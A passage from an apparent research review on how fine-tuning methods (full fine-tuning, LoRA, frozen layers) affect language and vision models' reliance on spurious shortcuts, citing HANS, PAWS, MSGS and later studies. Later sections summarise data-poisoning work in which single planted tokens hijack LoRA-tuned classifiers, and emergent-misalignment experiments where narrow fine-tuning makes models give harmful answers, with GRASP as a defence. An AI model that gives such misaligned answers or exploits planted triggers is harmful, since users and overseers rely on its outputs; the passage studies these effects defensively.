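In the CLIP experiment in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, by contrast, LP-FT, which updates every weight, beat a linear probe by 16.8 points on standard Waterbirds. This is less than the roughly 30 points that Yang and You and their colleagues gained on the ViT by changing how they trained the last layers of a frozen model. The networks and training recipes differ, so the comparison is only rough.

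Full fine-tuning can also do well when the training accounts for the shortcut. Zhang and Ré list six such methods that train all the weights of an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50, with worst-group accuracies from 78.7% to 89.0% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 89.8% on CelebA. The contrastive adapter on CLIP's ResNet-50, with about 1% as many trainable weights, scored 83.7% on Waterbirds and 90.0% on CelebA, though the two ResNet-50s were pretrained differently.

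*StarFT* (2025) takes a list of spurious concepts, described in words, and regularizes the model during fine-tuning so that it avoids extracting them along with the class. The stated aim is to preserve the pretrained model's robustness, on the view that the ordinary fine-tuning objective erodes it. This aim makes sense for changes of image style, where zero-shot CLIP is often strong. But zero-shot CLIP can get most of the worst group wrong on Waterbirds, so a method that only preserved the original behaviour would preserve the shortcut too.

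## Fine-tuning language models on sentence-pair tasks

Some language models relied more on a shortcut, the number of words two sentences share, after fine-tuning than before. They are therefore a more direct test of the claim than CLIP, which had little robustness to lose on Waterbirds.

### Word overlap, HANS and PAWS

MultiNLI is a natural language inference (NLI) dataset in which each pair consists of a premise and a hypothesis. When every word in the hypothesis also appears in the premise, the hypothesis usually follows from the premise. Models can therefore use word overlap as a second shortcut, alongside negation words.

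McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built a test set called HANS, in which the shortcut often fails. It covers three versions of the overlap rule:

| Rule | Premise | Hypothesis that doesn't follow |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap: any hypothesis made of the premise's words follows | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
| Subsequence: any unbroken run of its words follows | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
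| Constituent: any complete clause or phrase in it follows | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

In the first pair, all five words of the hypothesis occur in the premise, so the overlap is 100% and the shortcut gives "entailment". That is wrong because the actor paid. Swapping the two nouns gives "The actor paid the doctor", which contains the same five words and does follow from the premise. A classifier that only measures overlap must give both hypotheses the same answer, so it gets exactly one of them right.

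The same thing happens on HANS as a whole, where half of the pairs are entailments. A model that relies entirely on overlap scores 100% on that half, 0% on the other half and 50% overall. The non-entailment half corresponds to a minority group in MultiNLI. However, HANS sentences come from templates, so a low score can also result from the text being unfamiliar.

*PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) does something similar for paraphrases. It contains 108,463 pairs with high word overlap, made by swapping words and by translating sentences into another language and back. One pair is "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York". Models trained on earlier datasets scored below 40% on these pairs, and adding PAWS examples to their training data raised this to 85%.

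Most of the results below use a PAWS test set of 677 pairs made from Quora Question Pairs (QQP), a dataset of questions labelled as duplicates or not. Of these pairs, 71.8% are labelled "not a paraphrase", according to *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* (Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues, 2023), so always answering "paraphrase" gives an accuracy of 28.2%.

### Before and after fine-tuning on a small dataset

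Utama, Moosavi and colleagues (2021), in *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning*, tested RoBERTa-large, a text model with about 350 million weights, before and after fine-tuning. They turned each sentence pair into a fill-in-the-blank prompt, with the premise, a question mark, a blank and then the hypothesis. They classified the pair as entailment if the model's most likely word for the blank was "yes", neutral if it was "maybe" and contradiction if it was "no". The model can therefore classify pairs without any training on the task, much like zero-shot CLIP.

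They then fine-tuned the model on 16 to 512 examples per label, with five random training sets at each size. The table gives the median results for 512 examples per label, measured by accuracy for MultiNLI and HANS and by F1 (which combines precision and recall) for QQP and PAWS.

| RoBERTa-large | MultiNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 51.1 | 62.6 | 35.4 | 51.8 |
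| Full fine-tuning | 84.3 | 54.8 | 82.1 | 29.6 |
| With a penalty on moving the weights | 82.7 | 60.2 | 81.5 | 37.1 |
| Lowest 18 layers frozen | 76.5 | 61.6 | 78.6 | 35.6 |
| Lowest 12 layers frozen | 83.5 | 54.3 | 81.9 | 35.3 |
| Lowest 6 layers frozen | 84.2 | 52.9 | 82.1 | 32.7 |

Full fine-tuning raised MultiNLI accuracy by 33 points and lowered HANS accuracy by 7.8. Accuracy changed more within the HANS groups than it did overall. On the lexical-overlap pairs, accuracy on non-entailments fell below 10% as the training set grew, while accuracy on entailments reached 100%. The number of examples mattered more than the number of training steps, since training on 32 examples per label did less harm than training on 512 for the same number of steps. HANS accuracy also fell with three other prompts and in three other models.

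This is good direct evidence that fine-tuning removes robustness, because it compares the same model before and after. However, the model didn't have much robustness to lose, since a score of 62.6% is only 12.6 points above what the overlap rule gets. Utama and colleagues also didn't fit a new head on balanced data afterwards, so the model may still have encoded who paid whom but stopped using that information.

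Their penalty discourages fine-tuning from moving the weights $\theta_i$ away from their pretrained values $\theta_i^*$:

$$L = \alpha L_{\text{task}} + (1-\alpha)\,\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i (\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2 .$$

With the paper's setting of $\lambda = 5{,}000$, moving a single weight by 0.01 adds a penalty of 0.25, before multiplying by $1-\alpha$. The value of $\alpha$ rises during training and passes one half after 60% of the steps, so training first holds the weights close to their original values and gradually becomes ordinary fine-tuning.

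The penalty recovered 5.4 of the 7.8 points lost on HANS but lowered the MultiNLI score by 1.6 points. On PAWS, it recovered 7.5 of the 22.2 points lost. It helped most with medium-sized training sets of around 32 examples per label.

Freezing layers worked less reliably than penalizing how far the weights moved. With 18 layers frozen, HANS accuracy was almost back to its original level, but MultiNLI accuracy was 7.8 points lower than with full fine-tuning. With 6 or 12 layers frozen, HANS accuracy was slightly worse than with full fine-tuning. On the Scramble Test, another test of word order, the penalty raised accuracy from 50.1% to 55.4%, whereas freezing 18 layers lowered it to 45.3%.

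### The 727 counterexamples in MultiNLI

A training set of 512 examples per label, or 1,536 pairs in total, contains almost no examples that contradict the overlap shortcut. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020) reports that MultiNLI's roughly 393,000 training pairs include only 727 non-entailments (0.19%) in which every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. At that rate, 1,536 random pairs would include about three.

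Tu and colleagues fully fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on all of MultiNLI for 20 passes over the data, choosing the checkpoint by ordinary validation accuracy. Their HANS results look very different from those of Utama and colleagues, who tested the same four kinds of model:

| HANS accuracy | Before fine-tuning | After 1,536 examples | After about 393,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 55.9% | 50.1% | 62.5% |
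| BERT-large | 55.4% | 50.0% | 71.4% |
| RoBERTa-base | 58.1% | 49.9% | 74.1% |
| RoBERTa-large | 62.6% | 54.8% | 77.1% |

The last column comes from Tu and colleagues and the others from Utama and colleagues. The two papers differ in training recipe, and Tu and colleagues used a new classification head instead of the fill-in-the-blank format. The difference in format probably doesn't explain the recovery, because RoBERTa-large with a new head scored only 52.6% when fine-tuned on the small training set. So fine-tuning on little data seems to have lowered HANS accuracy in all four models, while long fine-tuning on the full dataset raised it above its starting point.

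Larger-scale pretraining also helped after full fine-tuning. The large model outscored the base model by 8.9 points for BERT (340 million weights versus 110 million) and by 3.0 points for RoBERTa. RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT but was pretrained on about ten times as much text, and it scored 11.6 points higher at the base size and 5.7 points higher at the large size. A BERT-base model trained from random weights scored 49.9%. LaBonte and colleagues found a similar trend with BERT size on MultiNLI, though for a different shortcut.

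To find out where the gains came from, Tu and colleagues removed increasing numbers of non-entailment training pairs, starting with those with the highest word overlap. HANS accuracy dropped sharply for every model. Removing the same number of random examples had little effect. After they removed 6.4%, or about 25,000 pairs if that is a share of the whole training set, most of the pretrained models did no better than guessing. RoBERTa-large did slightly better than the rest.

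The larger models had learned more from the few examples in which the shortcut fails, and without those examples nearly all of their advantage disappeared. Ghosal and colleagues saw the same dependence on Waterbirds when they removed waterbirds on land. This dependence could also reconcile the two papers on HANS. A model fine-tuned on a small sample learns that overlap predicts entailment but sees too few counterexamples to correct this, while the full dataset has hundreds.

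Learning from the counterexamples takes time. BERT-base's accuracy on MultiNLI levelled off after about three passes over the data, but its HANS accuracy kept rising until about the tenth. This is hard to explain if full fine-tuning steadily reduces a model's robustness. It also means that the usual short training understates the HANS accuracy BERT can reach. *UNMASK* (2026) reports 52.4% on HANS for ordinarily trained BERT-base, with only 9.5% on lexical-overlap non-entailments and a standard deviation of 9.8 points. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) trained BERT-base for three passes, to match earlier work, and notes that training for more than ten improves HANS performance significantly.

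Results on PAWS were much less encouraging. After fine-tuning on QQP, BERT-base scored 36.1%, BERT-large 40.1%, RoBERTa-base 42.6% and RoBERTa-large 39.5%. A BERT-base trained from random weights scored 40.6%, so pretraining hardly helped. All five models scored well below the 71.8% for always answering "not a paraphrase".

QQP has only 247 non-paraphrases in which both questions use exactly the same words, but this scarcity does not fully explain why models find PAWS difficult. Tu and colleagues trained models directly on 11,990 examples from HANS or PAWS. The models quickly reached 100% accuracy on HANS but struggled to reach about 90% on PAWS, even with all the examples. PAWS sentences are longer (20.7 words on average, against 9.2 in HANS) and have more complex grammar. The number of counterexamples a model needs evidently depends on how hard the core feature is to learn.

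### How much pretraining changes the feature that a model uses

The counterexample account does not cover training data that contain no counterexamples. Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) set up that situation in *Learning Which Features Matter*. Their dataset, MSGS, pairs each of four linguistic features with each of five surface features to make 20 classification tasks.

In one task, every training sentence with label 1 has its main verb in the "-ing" form and contains the word "the", and every sentence with label 0 has neither property. A model can fit the training data perfectly using either property alone. Each test sentence has only one of the two properties. If the model assigns label 1 to a sentence with an "-ing" main verb and no "the", it has learned the grammatical rule.

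The researchers pretrained 12 RoBERTa models, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words, and added the public RoBERTa-base, which was pretrained on about 30 billion words. They fine-tuned all 13 in the same way and computed the correlation between each model's predictions and the linguistic labels on the test sentences. The correlation is 1 if the model always follows the linguistic feature and −1 if it always follows the surface feature.

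With no counterexamples in the training data, the models pretrained on up to 1 billion words mostly followed the surface feature. Only the public RoBERTa-base, pretrained on 30 billion words, followed the linguistic feature with some regularity, and it still often followed the surface feature. The shift toward the linguistic feature therefore occurs somewhere between 1 billion and 30 billion words.

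Warstadt and colleagues located the change more precisely by replacing 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the 10,000 training sentences with counterexamples in which only the linguistic feature matched the label.

| Words of pretraining | Counterexamples at which the linguistic feature takes over |
|---|---|
| 1 million | Not fully, even with 100 |
| 10 million or 100 million | Between 30 and 100 |
| 1 billion | Between 10 and 30 |
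| About 30 billion | Already partly with none |

These are overall trends, and results varied a lot between tasks. The models seldom used sentence length, even without counterexamples, but they strongly favoured capitalisation. In a task that set irregular past-tense verbs against title case, RoBERTa-base needed 10 counterexamples, and the models pretrained on 100 million or 1 billion words needed 100.

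Most of the small models could already recognise the linguistic features. When Warstadt and colleagues fine-tuned them on data where only one feature predicted the label, the models scored nearly perfectly, with two exceptions, both for models pretrained on less than 100 million words. The overall comparison excluded runs that failed this check. The core feature was therefore available with much less pretraining than full fine-tuning needed to use it. Beyond supplying the feature, larger pretraining made fine-tuning more likely to use it rather than the shortcut.

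This result is strong evidence against the idea that full fine-tuning cancels the benefits of scale. The fine-tuning method stayed the same and the shortcut matched every label, yet more pretraining made the model rely more on the core feature. The reason isn't clear. Longer pretraining may make linguistic features more prominent in the model's representations, and so easier for gradient descent to use, but Warstadt and colleagues didn't measure this.

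The models in this comparison differ in more than the amount of training data. The researchers allowed smaller networks for the smaller datasets, and the public RoBERTa-base was trained on a broader mix of text. Later results also suggest that factors other than the amount of text matter. According to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), models trained on small amounts of text still mostly follow surface features in MSGS, and more text generally helps. But one of these models, ELC-BERT, sometimes follows the linguistic features more than the far larger Llama 2 does.

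### Larger models fine-tuned on 16 examples

Mosbach and colleagues returned to the small-data setting with much larger models. They fine-tuned seven OPT language models, which had from 125 million to 30 billion weights and were all pretrained on the same text. Each training set had 16 examples, drawn either from MultiNLI without its neutral pairs or from RTE, another inference dataset. They repeated each run with ten random training sets and tested the models on the lexical-overlap part of HANS.

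The smallest model scored close to 50%. The table shows how many points higher the larger models scored on average. (These gains come from differences that Mosbach and colleagues report to the nearest point, so they can be off by about one.)

| OPT model | MultiNLI, checkpoint chosen on MultiNLI | MultiNLI, checkpoint chosen on HANS | RTE, checkpoint chosen on RTE | RTE, checkpoint chosen on HANS |
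|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 2 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| 2.7 billion | 1 | 4 | 3 | 10 |
| 6.7 billion | 10 | 13 | 12 | 15 |
| 13 billion | 11 | 14 | 14 | 17 |
| 30 billion | 7 | 17 | 9 | 15 |

Robustness after fine-tuning clearly rose with model size, but not steadily, and even the best average was below 70%. Results also varied widely between training sets. Some of the large models did as well on HANS as on ordinary sentence pairs, while others with the same settings did worse.

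Choosing the checkpoint by HANS accuracy uses information that an ordinary user wouldn't have, and it raises the score of the 30-billion-parameter model trained on MultiNLI by about ten points. However, when the 13-billion-parameter model was trained on 128 examples, 50 random HANS pairs were enough to tell good checkpoints from bad ones. Some runs changed abruptly after about 75 steps, so a single score at the end of training can be misleading.

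A random set of 16 MultiNLI examples will almost never include one of the 727 counterexamples, so learning from counterexamples can't explain why the larger OPT models did better. Their pretraining must have made them less likely to rely on overlap, which is closer to what Warstadt and colleagues found. As the training sets grew to 128 examples, the smallest models still did poorly on HANS, in line with Utama and colleagues' results, while the larger ones improved.

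The study has no scores for the models before any adaptation, so it can't show whether fine-tuning made them more or less robust. The results were similar with LoRA and with a second family of models, Pythia. The PAWS results reveal little, because only 10 of the 70 models fine-tuned on QQP beat the majority-class baseline even on ordinary question pairs.

### Newer decoder models

In *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI*, Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash before and after fine-tuning on 10,000 examples from SNLI, the predecessor of MultiNLI. The OPT experiments lack this comparison. Before fine-tuning, the prompt included a few examples. The results after fine-tuning are averages over five runs.

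| Accuracy | SNLI | Six harder NLI test sets | Five easier NLI test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, before | 85.0% | 64.8% | 83.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, after | 92.5% | 59.6% | 79.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, before | 82.4% | 76.9% | 79.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, after | 92.6% | 65.9% | 81.4% |

Both models improved on SNLI but got worse on the harder sets, by 5.1 and 11.0 points. So the trade-off that Utama and colleagues found in RoBERTa also occurs in much more capable models.

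The researchers classed a test set as "harder" if the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini scored below 70% on it. This exaggerates GPT-4o-mini's drop, because sets on which fine-tuning lowered its score a lot were more likely to qualify. This selection effect can't be the main reason for the drop, because Gemini's scores weren't used in the selection and Gemini lost twice as much.

It is less certain that a shortcut caused the losses. The harder sets include pairs that people wrote to fool models and pairs that depend on implied meaning, but not HANS or PAWS. Fine-tuning may partly have taught the models SNLI's conventions about what counts as entailment. The companies also run the fine-tuning themselves, so it isn't clear whether it updates every weight.

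A large model can lose robustness in fine-tuning and still be more robust than a small one. After fine-tuning on all 550,000 SNLI examples, RoBERTa-large scored 42.6% on the harder sets and DeBERTa-large, a stronger model of the same kind, scored 48.4%. Gemini, after fine-tuning, scored more than 17 points higher than DeBERTa-large.

The choice of training examples also made some difference. Replacing up to 15% of GPT-4o-mini's training examples (at most 500 for each of the three labels) with ones it was uncertain about raised accuracy on the harder sets by 1.5 points, but the gain was statistically significant only with 20 runs. For Gemini, using longer and more complex synthetic examples raised accuracy on these sets by 2.8 points, about a quarter of the accuracy lost in fine-tuning.

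In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested two open models from 2024, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on HANS. They first fine-tuned the models on a small part of MultiNLI, apparently with LoRA, their default method. Both models scored 92% to 93% on MultiNLI. On HANS, they got over 99% of the entailments right but only 39.2% and 45.1% of the non-entailments.

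Models with over 7 billion weights can still rely heavily on word overlap. Their overall HANS scores, 69.6% and 72.2%, are below the 77.1% that RoBERTa-large reached in 2020 after long training on the full dataset. Gao and colleagues give no scores from before tuning, so the models may have learned the shortcut during tuning or already had it.

They also tried stating the right principle in words during training. Their method adds a loss for predicting the label after a helpful instruction and subtracts a small loss for predicting it after a misleading one. The test prompts contain neither instruction. Accuracy on the non-entailments rose to only 47.5% for Llama and 50.3% for Qwen.

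## LoRA against full fine-tuning when the data contain shortcuts

The two open models that Gao and colleagues tuned, apparently with LoRA, got most of the HANS non-entailments wrong. A common argument predicts better results, because LoRA changes a model less than full fine-tuning does and so should keep more of the robustness from pretraining. The argument holds only if LoRA does change the model less in practice and the changes it leaves out are the ones that would have taught the model the shortcut.

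### What the rank limit restricts

Any change to a weight matrix is a sum of simple pieces,

$$\Delta W = s_1 u_1 v_1^\top + s_2 u_2 v_2^\top + \dots + s_r u_r v_r^\top .$$

Each piece of the weight update responds to one direction $v_i$ of the input and changes the output along one direction $u_i$. Its size is the singular value $s_i$. LoRA with rank 8 allows at most eight pieces, whereas full fine-tuning of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix allows up to 4,096. Neither method limits their sizes. One piece of size 5 is a bigger overall change than 1,000 pieces of size 0.1, whose combined size is $0.1\sqrt{1000} \approx 3.2$.

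LoRA updates use far fewer directions than full fine-tuning updates, but even a few directions can evidently do harm. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (Alderete, Betageri and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Biderman and colleagues that a full fine-tuning update needs 10 to 100 times the rank of a typical LoRA adapter to explain 90% of its variance. It also cites Shuttleworth and colleagues, who trained LoRA on six tasks to nearly the accuracy of full fine-tuning and found that it had added new directions, almost orthogonal to the pretrained ones, that caused forgetting.

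LoRA's rank limit could even favour a shortcut. Suppose full fine-tuning would produce an update with one rank-1 shortcut component of size 10, because the shortcut is the same in every example, and 16 rank-1 task components of size 1 each, because the task has many parts. The closest rank-1 approximation to this update contains only the shortcut. The closest rank-8 approximation adds seven task components, and including all 16 requires rank 17.

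If instead the core feature needs a large change in one direction and the shortcut needs small changes in 16, then by the same calculation a low rank keeps the core feature and drops most of the shortcut. The effect of a low rank therefore depends on which of the two takes fewer directions, and that will vary between datasets. LoRA training also doesn't necessarily find the closest approximation to what full fine-tuning would have learned.

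### A shortcut that needs one direction

A single word can be a one-direction shortcut. Suppose that a date appears in every training text of class 0 and in no others. Let $e$ be the direction that represents the date inside the network, and $u$ a direction that later layers treat as evidence for class 0. The rank-1 update $\Delta W = s\,u e^\top$ changes the output for an input $x$ by

$$\Delta W x = s\,(e^\top x)\,u .$$

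This adds evidence for class 0 wherever the date occurs and adds nothing for words orthogonal to it.

In *LoRA Users Beware*, Sekhsaria, Mateos Salles and colleagues (2025) planted tokens of this kind in fine-tuning data, and LoRA picked up the shortcut even at rank 1. According to the paper's project page, the base model put 14,003 of 25,000 examples in class 0 and the rest in class 1. After training at the highest injection rate with a single date token tied to class 0, the model put 24,686 of them in class 0. With the token tied to class 1, it put 24,488 in class 1. *Paraphrasing Away Malicious Tokens*, a related paper covering three model families (LLaMA-3, OpenELM and Snowflake Arctic) and four datasets, also reports that one planted token can dominate the predictions.

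These counts show that a rank-1 update is enough to learn a shortcut, but not how LoRA compares with full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning learned the digit shortcut on the dominoes, so it would probably learn a planted date too.

A higher LoRA rank made the models rely more on the planted token when the researchers corrupted the data lightly, but made them more robust when the corruption was aggressive. *LoRA Users Beware* warns in its conference abstract that the leanest LoRA setups are the most vulnerable to aggressive attacks.

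The approximation argument can explain both effects. If heavy corruption makes the shortcut the largest component, a low rank leaves little capacity for the task, so a higher rank helps. With light corruption, the shortcut is smaller than the task components, so a low rank may exclude it while a higher rank lets the model learn it. This can only be part of the explanation, though, because a rank-1 LoRA learned the shortcut from single tokens.

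*Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?* (2025) analyses theoretically how LoRA responds to deliberately corrupted training data. It identifies LoRA's rank and the variance of its initial weights as crucial to robustness. LoRA models that differ in these settings can therefore respond quite differently to the same bad data.

### GRASP

If a shortcut takes up one strong direction, it should be possible to find that direction in the weights and block it. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, propose a method for this called GRASP, which needs no labels for the shortcut:

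1. Train LoRA in the ordinary way.
2. For each adapted weight matrix, record the directions $u$ and $v$ of the largest piece of the update. Discard the trained weights.
3. Train a new LoRA from the pretrained model, and remove the component along that piece from every gradient $g$:

$$g \leftarrow g - (u^\top g\, v)\, u v^\top .$$

If $u$ and $v$ both point along the first axis, the last step sets the top-left entry of the gradient to zero and leaves the other entries unchanged. GRASP doesn't remove what the pretrained model already encoded along this piece; it only stops fine-tuning from adding to it.

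The theory makes three assumptions. Every training example pushes the weights in the same shortcut direction $u_S v_S^\top$, with an average strength of $\bar\alpha$. The average push from the task, $\mu_T$, spreads about evenly over $r_T$ directions. And the shortcut's push is much stronger than the task's, because the pretrained model didn't expect the shortcut and the task to go together. Under these assumptions, the largest piece of the LoRA update satisfies

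$$|u^\top u_S|\,|v^\top v_S| \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{2\lVert \mu_T\rVert}{\bar\alpha\sqrt{r_T}} - \text{noise},$$

where the noise shrinks as the dataset grows. A value of 1 means a perfect match. In the earlier example, the shortcut has strength 10 and the task has 16 pieces of size 1, so $\lVert\mu_T\rVert = 4$ and the bound is $1 - 8/40 = 0.8$.

The theorem nearly assumes the conclusion of the one-direction argument, so most of the evidence for it has to come from the experiments. Two of them involve *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning on a narrow bad task makes a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. The first trains a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model to write code with hidden security flaws. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues treat the malicious persona behind every example as the shortcut. In support, they cite an earlier experiment by Betley and colleagues in which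 the same insecure code caused no broad misalignment when it came with an educational framing.

The other two experiments use a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights. One trains it on subtly wrong medical advice, and the other on financial posts from Reddit, 70% of them right-leaning and 30% neutral.

| Training data | Unwanted behaviour, plain LoRA | Unwanted behaviour, GRASP | Task score, plain LoRA | Task score, GRASP |
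|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 59.1% misaligned answers | 0.0% | 93.9% | 92.3% |
| Bad medical advice | 2.5% misaligned answers | 0.6% | 2.28 out of 5 | 2.28 out of 5 |
| Right-leaning finance posts | 0.473 political lean | 0.397 | 0.77 out of 5 | 0.99 out of 5 |

The task scores measure how often the code has a vulnerability, how closely the medical answers follow the style of the training data, and how substantive the financial advice is. Political lean is scored from 0 (left) to 1 (right) on topics other than finance.

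The insecure-code result is the most convincing. Blocking the largest direction removed the misalignment and lowered the task score by 1.6 points, when it should have ruined that score if the direction had held mainly the task. The result looks a little less striking because most of the misaligned answers from plain LoRA were also incoherent, and leaving out incoherent answers reduces the misaligned share from 59.1% to 4.0%. GRASP also needed three passes over the data to reach 92.3%, up from 86.2% after two.

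The finance result is weaker. The model's political lean was 0.336 before fine-tuning, so GRASP removed a little over half of the drift. Fine-tuning also worsened the model's financial advice, which had scored 1.69 beforehand, and GRASP recovered only a small part of that loss. The result therefore hardly shows that GRASP preserves a skill learned in fine-tuning.

The sizes of the pieces fit the assumptions. In the medical and finance experiments, the largest piece accounted for 60% and 63% of the variance of the update on average, and was 2.3 and 2.8 times the size of the second largest, respectively. With LoRA at rank 16, each piece would account for about 6% if the variance were spread evenly. LoRA might also produce one dominant piece on clean data, so finding one doesn't prove there is a shortcut.

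"One direction" here also means one per adapted matrix, or 448 in the larger model and 196 in the smaller. A shortcut may not stay in the direction where it was first found. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues tried a variant that blocked a direction found from labelled answers. Misalignment was 1.0% after one pass but 9.8% after two, which they attribute to the model learning new directions for the persona. This did not happen with GRASP's own directions.

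GRASP's experiments give decent support to the idea that a shortcut can concentrate in very few directions. They don't support the further idea that LoRA is more prone to shortcuts than full fine-tuning, because they all use LoRA, at rank 16 or 32. The theorem treats the update as a sum of gradients and doesn't use the rank limit, so the shortcut would also be the largest part of a full fine-tuning update. The experiments also don't report group accuracy, because the persona is present in every insecure-code example and there is no minority group to test.

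### Accuracy across subgroups

Most comparisons that report accuracy by group look at groups of people. *On Fairness of Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Models* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on subgroups such as genders, races and religions. It used two image models, ViT-Base and Swin-v2-Large, and two language models, Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B. Besides accuracy, it measured calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right) and resistance to membership inference (attempts to tell whether an example was in the training data).

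LoRA sometimes worsened the differences between subgroups, but with no consistent pattern. In many other cases it was as fair as full fine-tuning or fairer, and the choice of rank had little effect. *FairLoRA* (2024) likewise found that, for vision models, LoRA sometimes performed worse than full fine-tuning on a particular combination of dataset, model and metric, but did not systematically disadvantage particular groups, even at the lowest rank tested.

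In contrast, *Low-rank finetuning for LLMs* (2024) found in its classification experiments that lower ranks widened the gap between majority and minority groups and reduced accuracy on under-represented groups. Its explanation is that a small-rank update may miss important information in the fine-tuning data. If so, accuracy would plausibly fall first on rare groups, because they contribute least to the average loss.

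The same paper also fine-tuned models to make them less toxic, and low-rank models tended to keep the pretrained model's toxicity. This is the opposite of the benefit claimed for LoRA. The problem came from pretraining, much like the gender bias that full fine-tuning could overwrite in Wang and Russakovsky's experiments.

These results give little direct evidence about shortcuts. A model can be less accurate for one religion without using a shortcut, because the training data include few examples for that religion or because those examples are harder. The closest to a direct test is Mosbach and colleagues' work on HANS, which favoured neither method.

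### FiLoRA

*FiLoRA* (Chung, Han and colleagues, 2025) compared full fine-tuning, LoRA and prompting on three tasks whose data contain known shortcuts. In one, the model predicts a film's genre from its poster and plot summary, and the poster's colours and typography are shortcuts. In the other two, the model recognises emotions in recordings of actors, and the shortcuts include the speaker's identity. The baseline models were Qwen2.5-VL for the films and Qwen2.5-Omni for the recordings.

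Chung and colleagues removed the shortcut cues and counted how many predictions stayed the same. They also suppressed the cues gradually and tracked accuracy. For full fine-tuning, LoRA and prompting, a substantial share of predictions changed when the cues were removed, and accuracy fell sharply even under mild suppression. These results support the claim that all three methods depend on the cues. However, the paper plots these baseline results without giving the values, so they can't be used to rank the methods reliably.

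If the prompting baseline involved no training, as its name suggests, the model already depended on shortcuts before fine-tuning, so a gentler form of fine-tuning had no robustness to protect. Removing cues can also cause a model to make errors simply because the input looks unfamiliar. Ordinary backgrounds may have had this effect on the Waterbirds networks trained on grey backgrounds.

FiLoRA itself splits the LoRA update into parts for different kinds of processing, such as the meaning of text or visual appearance. An instruction $I$, for example to ignore visual style, sets a gate between 0 and 1 for each part:

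$$W' = W + \sum_{k} \gamma_k(I)\, \Delta W_k .$$

Some training instructions tell the model to rely on the shortcut cues. The labels used with these instructions are predictions from another model that was told to use only those cues. On the film data, these predictions matched the true labels 68% of the time.

Chung and colleagues then measured how much changing a gate affects the log-probability of the output. Higher values mean the prediction depends more on that kind of feature.

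| Instruction | Core features | Shortcut features | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus on the core | 0.184 | 0.071 | 2.59 |
| Neutral | 0.112 | 0.098 | 1.14 |
| Ignore the core | 0.069 | 0.153 | 0.45 |

FiLoRA uses rank 8 throughout and keeps the pretrained weights frozen, yet the ratio changes almost sixfold with the instruction. A rank limit therefore doesn't determine how much a model relies on a shortcut, at least when training specifies which features to use, which ordinary LoRA training doesn't do.

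Chung and colleagues also varied the size of the film model. With 7 billion weights and a neutral instruction, sensitivity was 0.11 for core features and 0.16 for shortcut features. With 32 billion weights, the figures were 0.17 and 0.21. The ratio of core to shortcut sensitivity rose slightly, from 0.69 to 0.81, but the larger model still depended more on shortcut features than on core features. This is one pair of models on one dataset, and the measurements describe FiLoRA's gates, so we can't infer from them how ordinary LoRA changes with scale.

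### The learning-rate confound

Alderete and colleagues show that it can be misleading to compare LoRA with full fine-tuning at each method's customary learning rate and attribute the difference in accuracy to the method, as many comparisons do. They trained models on 29,095 examples to classify chatbot prompts as safe or unsafe. The main comparison used a text encoder with about 400 million weights, and LoRA with rank 16 trained about a fiftieth as many weights as full fine-tuning. They ran each method 15 times with different random seeds.

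The first comparison followed earlier work in using a learning rate of 0.0002 for LoRA and 0.00002 for full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning was 2.06 points ahead. The researchers then tried six learning rates for each method, with five runs per rate, and chose the rate that did best on validation data. For both methods, the chosen rate was a quarter of the original. They repeated the comparison at these new rates with 15 new runs per method.

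| Learning rates | LoRA | Full fine-tuning | 90% interval for full fine-tuning's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customary | 82.57% | 84.63% | 1.17 to 2.95 points |
| Tuned separately | 84.45% | 84.07% | −0.75 to 0.00 points |

Before any run, the researchers decided to call the methods equivalent if this interval lay entirely within 2 points of zero. The first test was inconclusive because its interval crosses that limit. The second test met the criterion for equivalence, with an interval well inside the limit.

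LoRA gained more from tuning the learning rate because it was more sensitive to it. On the validation data, LoRA scored between 86.3% and 86.9% at the three lowest rates, 83.6% at the customary rate and 68.0% at five times that rate. Full fine-tuning still scored 83.2% at five times its customary rate. Tuning also reduced the standard deviation between LoRA runs from 1.99 points to 0.65.

The way Alderete and colleagues scaled the LoRA update may have contributed. They multiplied it by $\alpha/\sqrt r = 64/4 = 16$, whereas the usual $\alpha/r$ would have been 4. With their optimizer, AdamW, the same learning rate then changes the model about four times as much at the start of training. But full fine-tuning also did best at a quarter of its usual rate, so the scaling can't be the only cause.

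These percentages are balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on safe and unsafe prompts. Because this is a form of average accuracy, not worst-group accuracy, the equivalence doesn't show which method handles shortcuts better. If anything, the learning rate should matter more for the worst group than for the average, as training settings did on Waterbirds.

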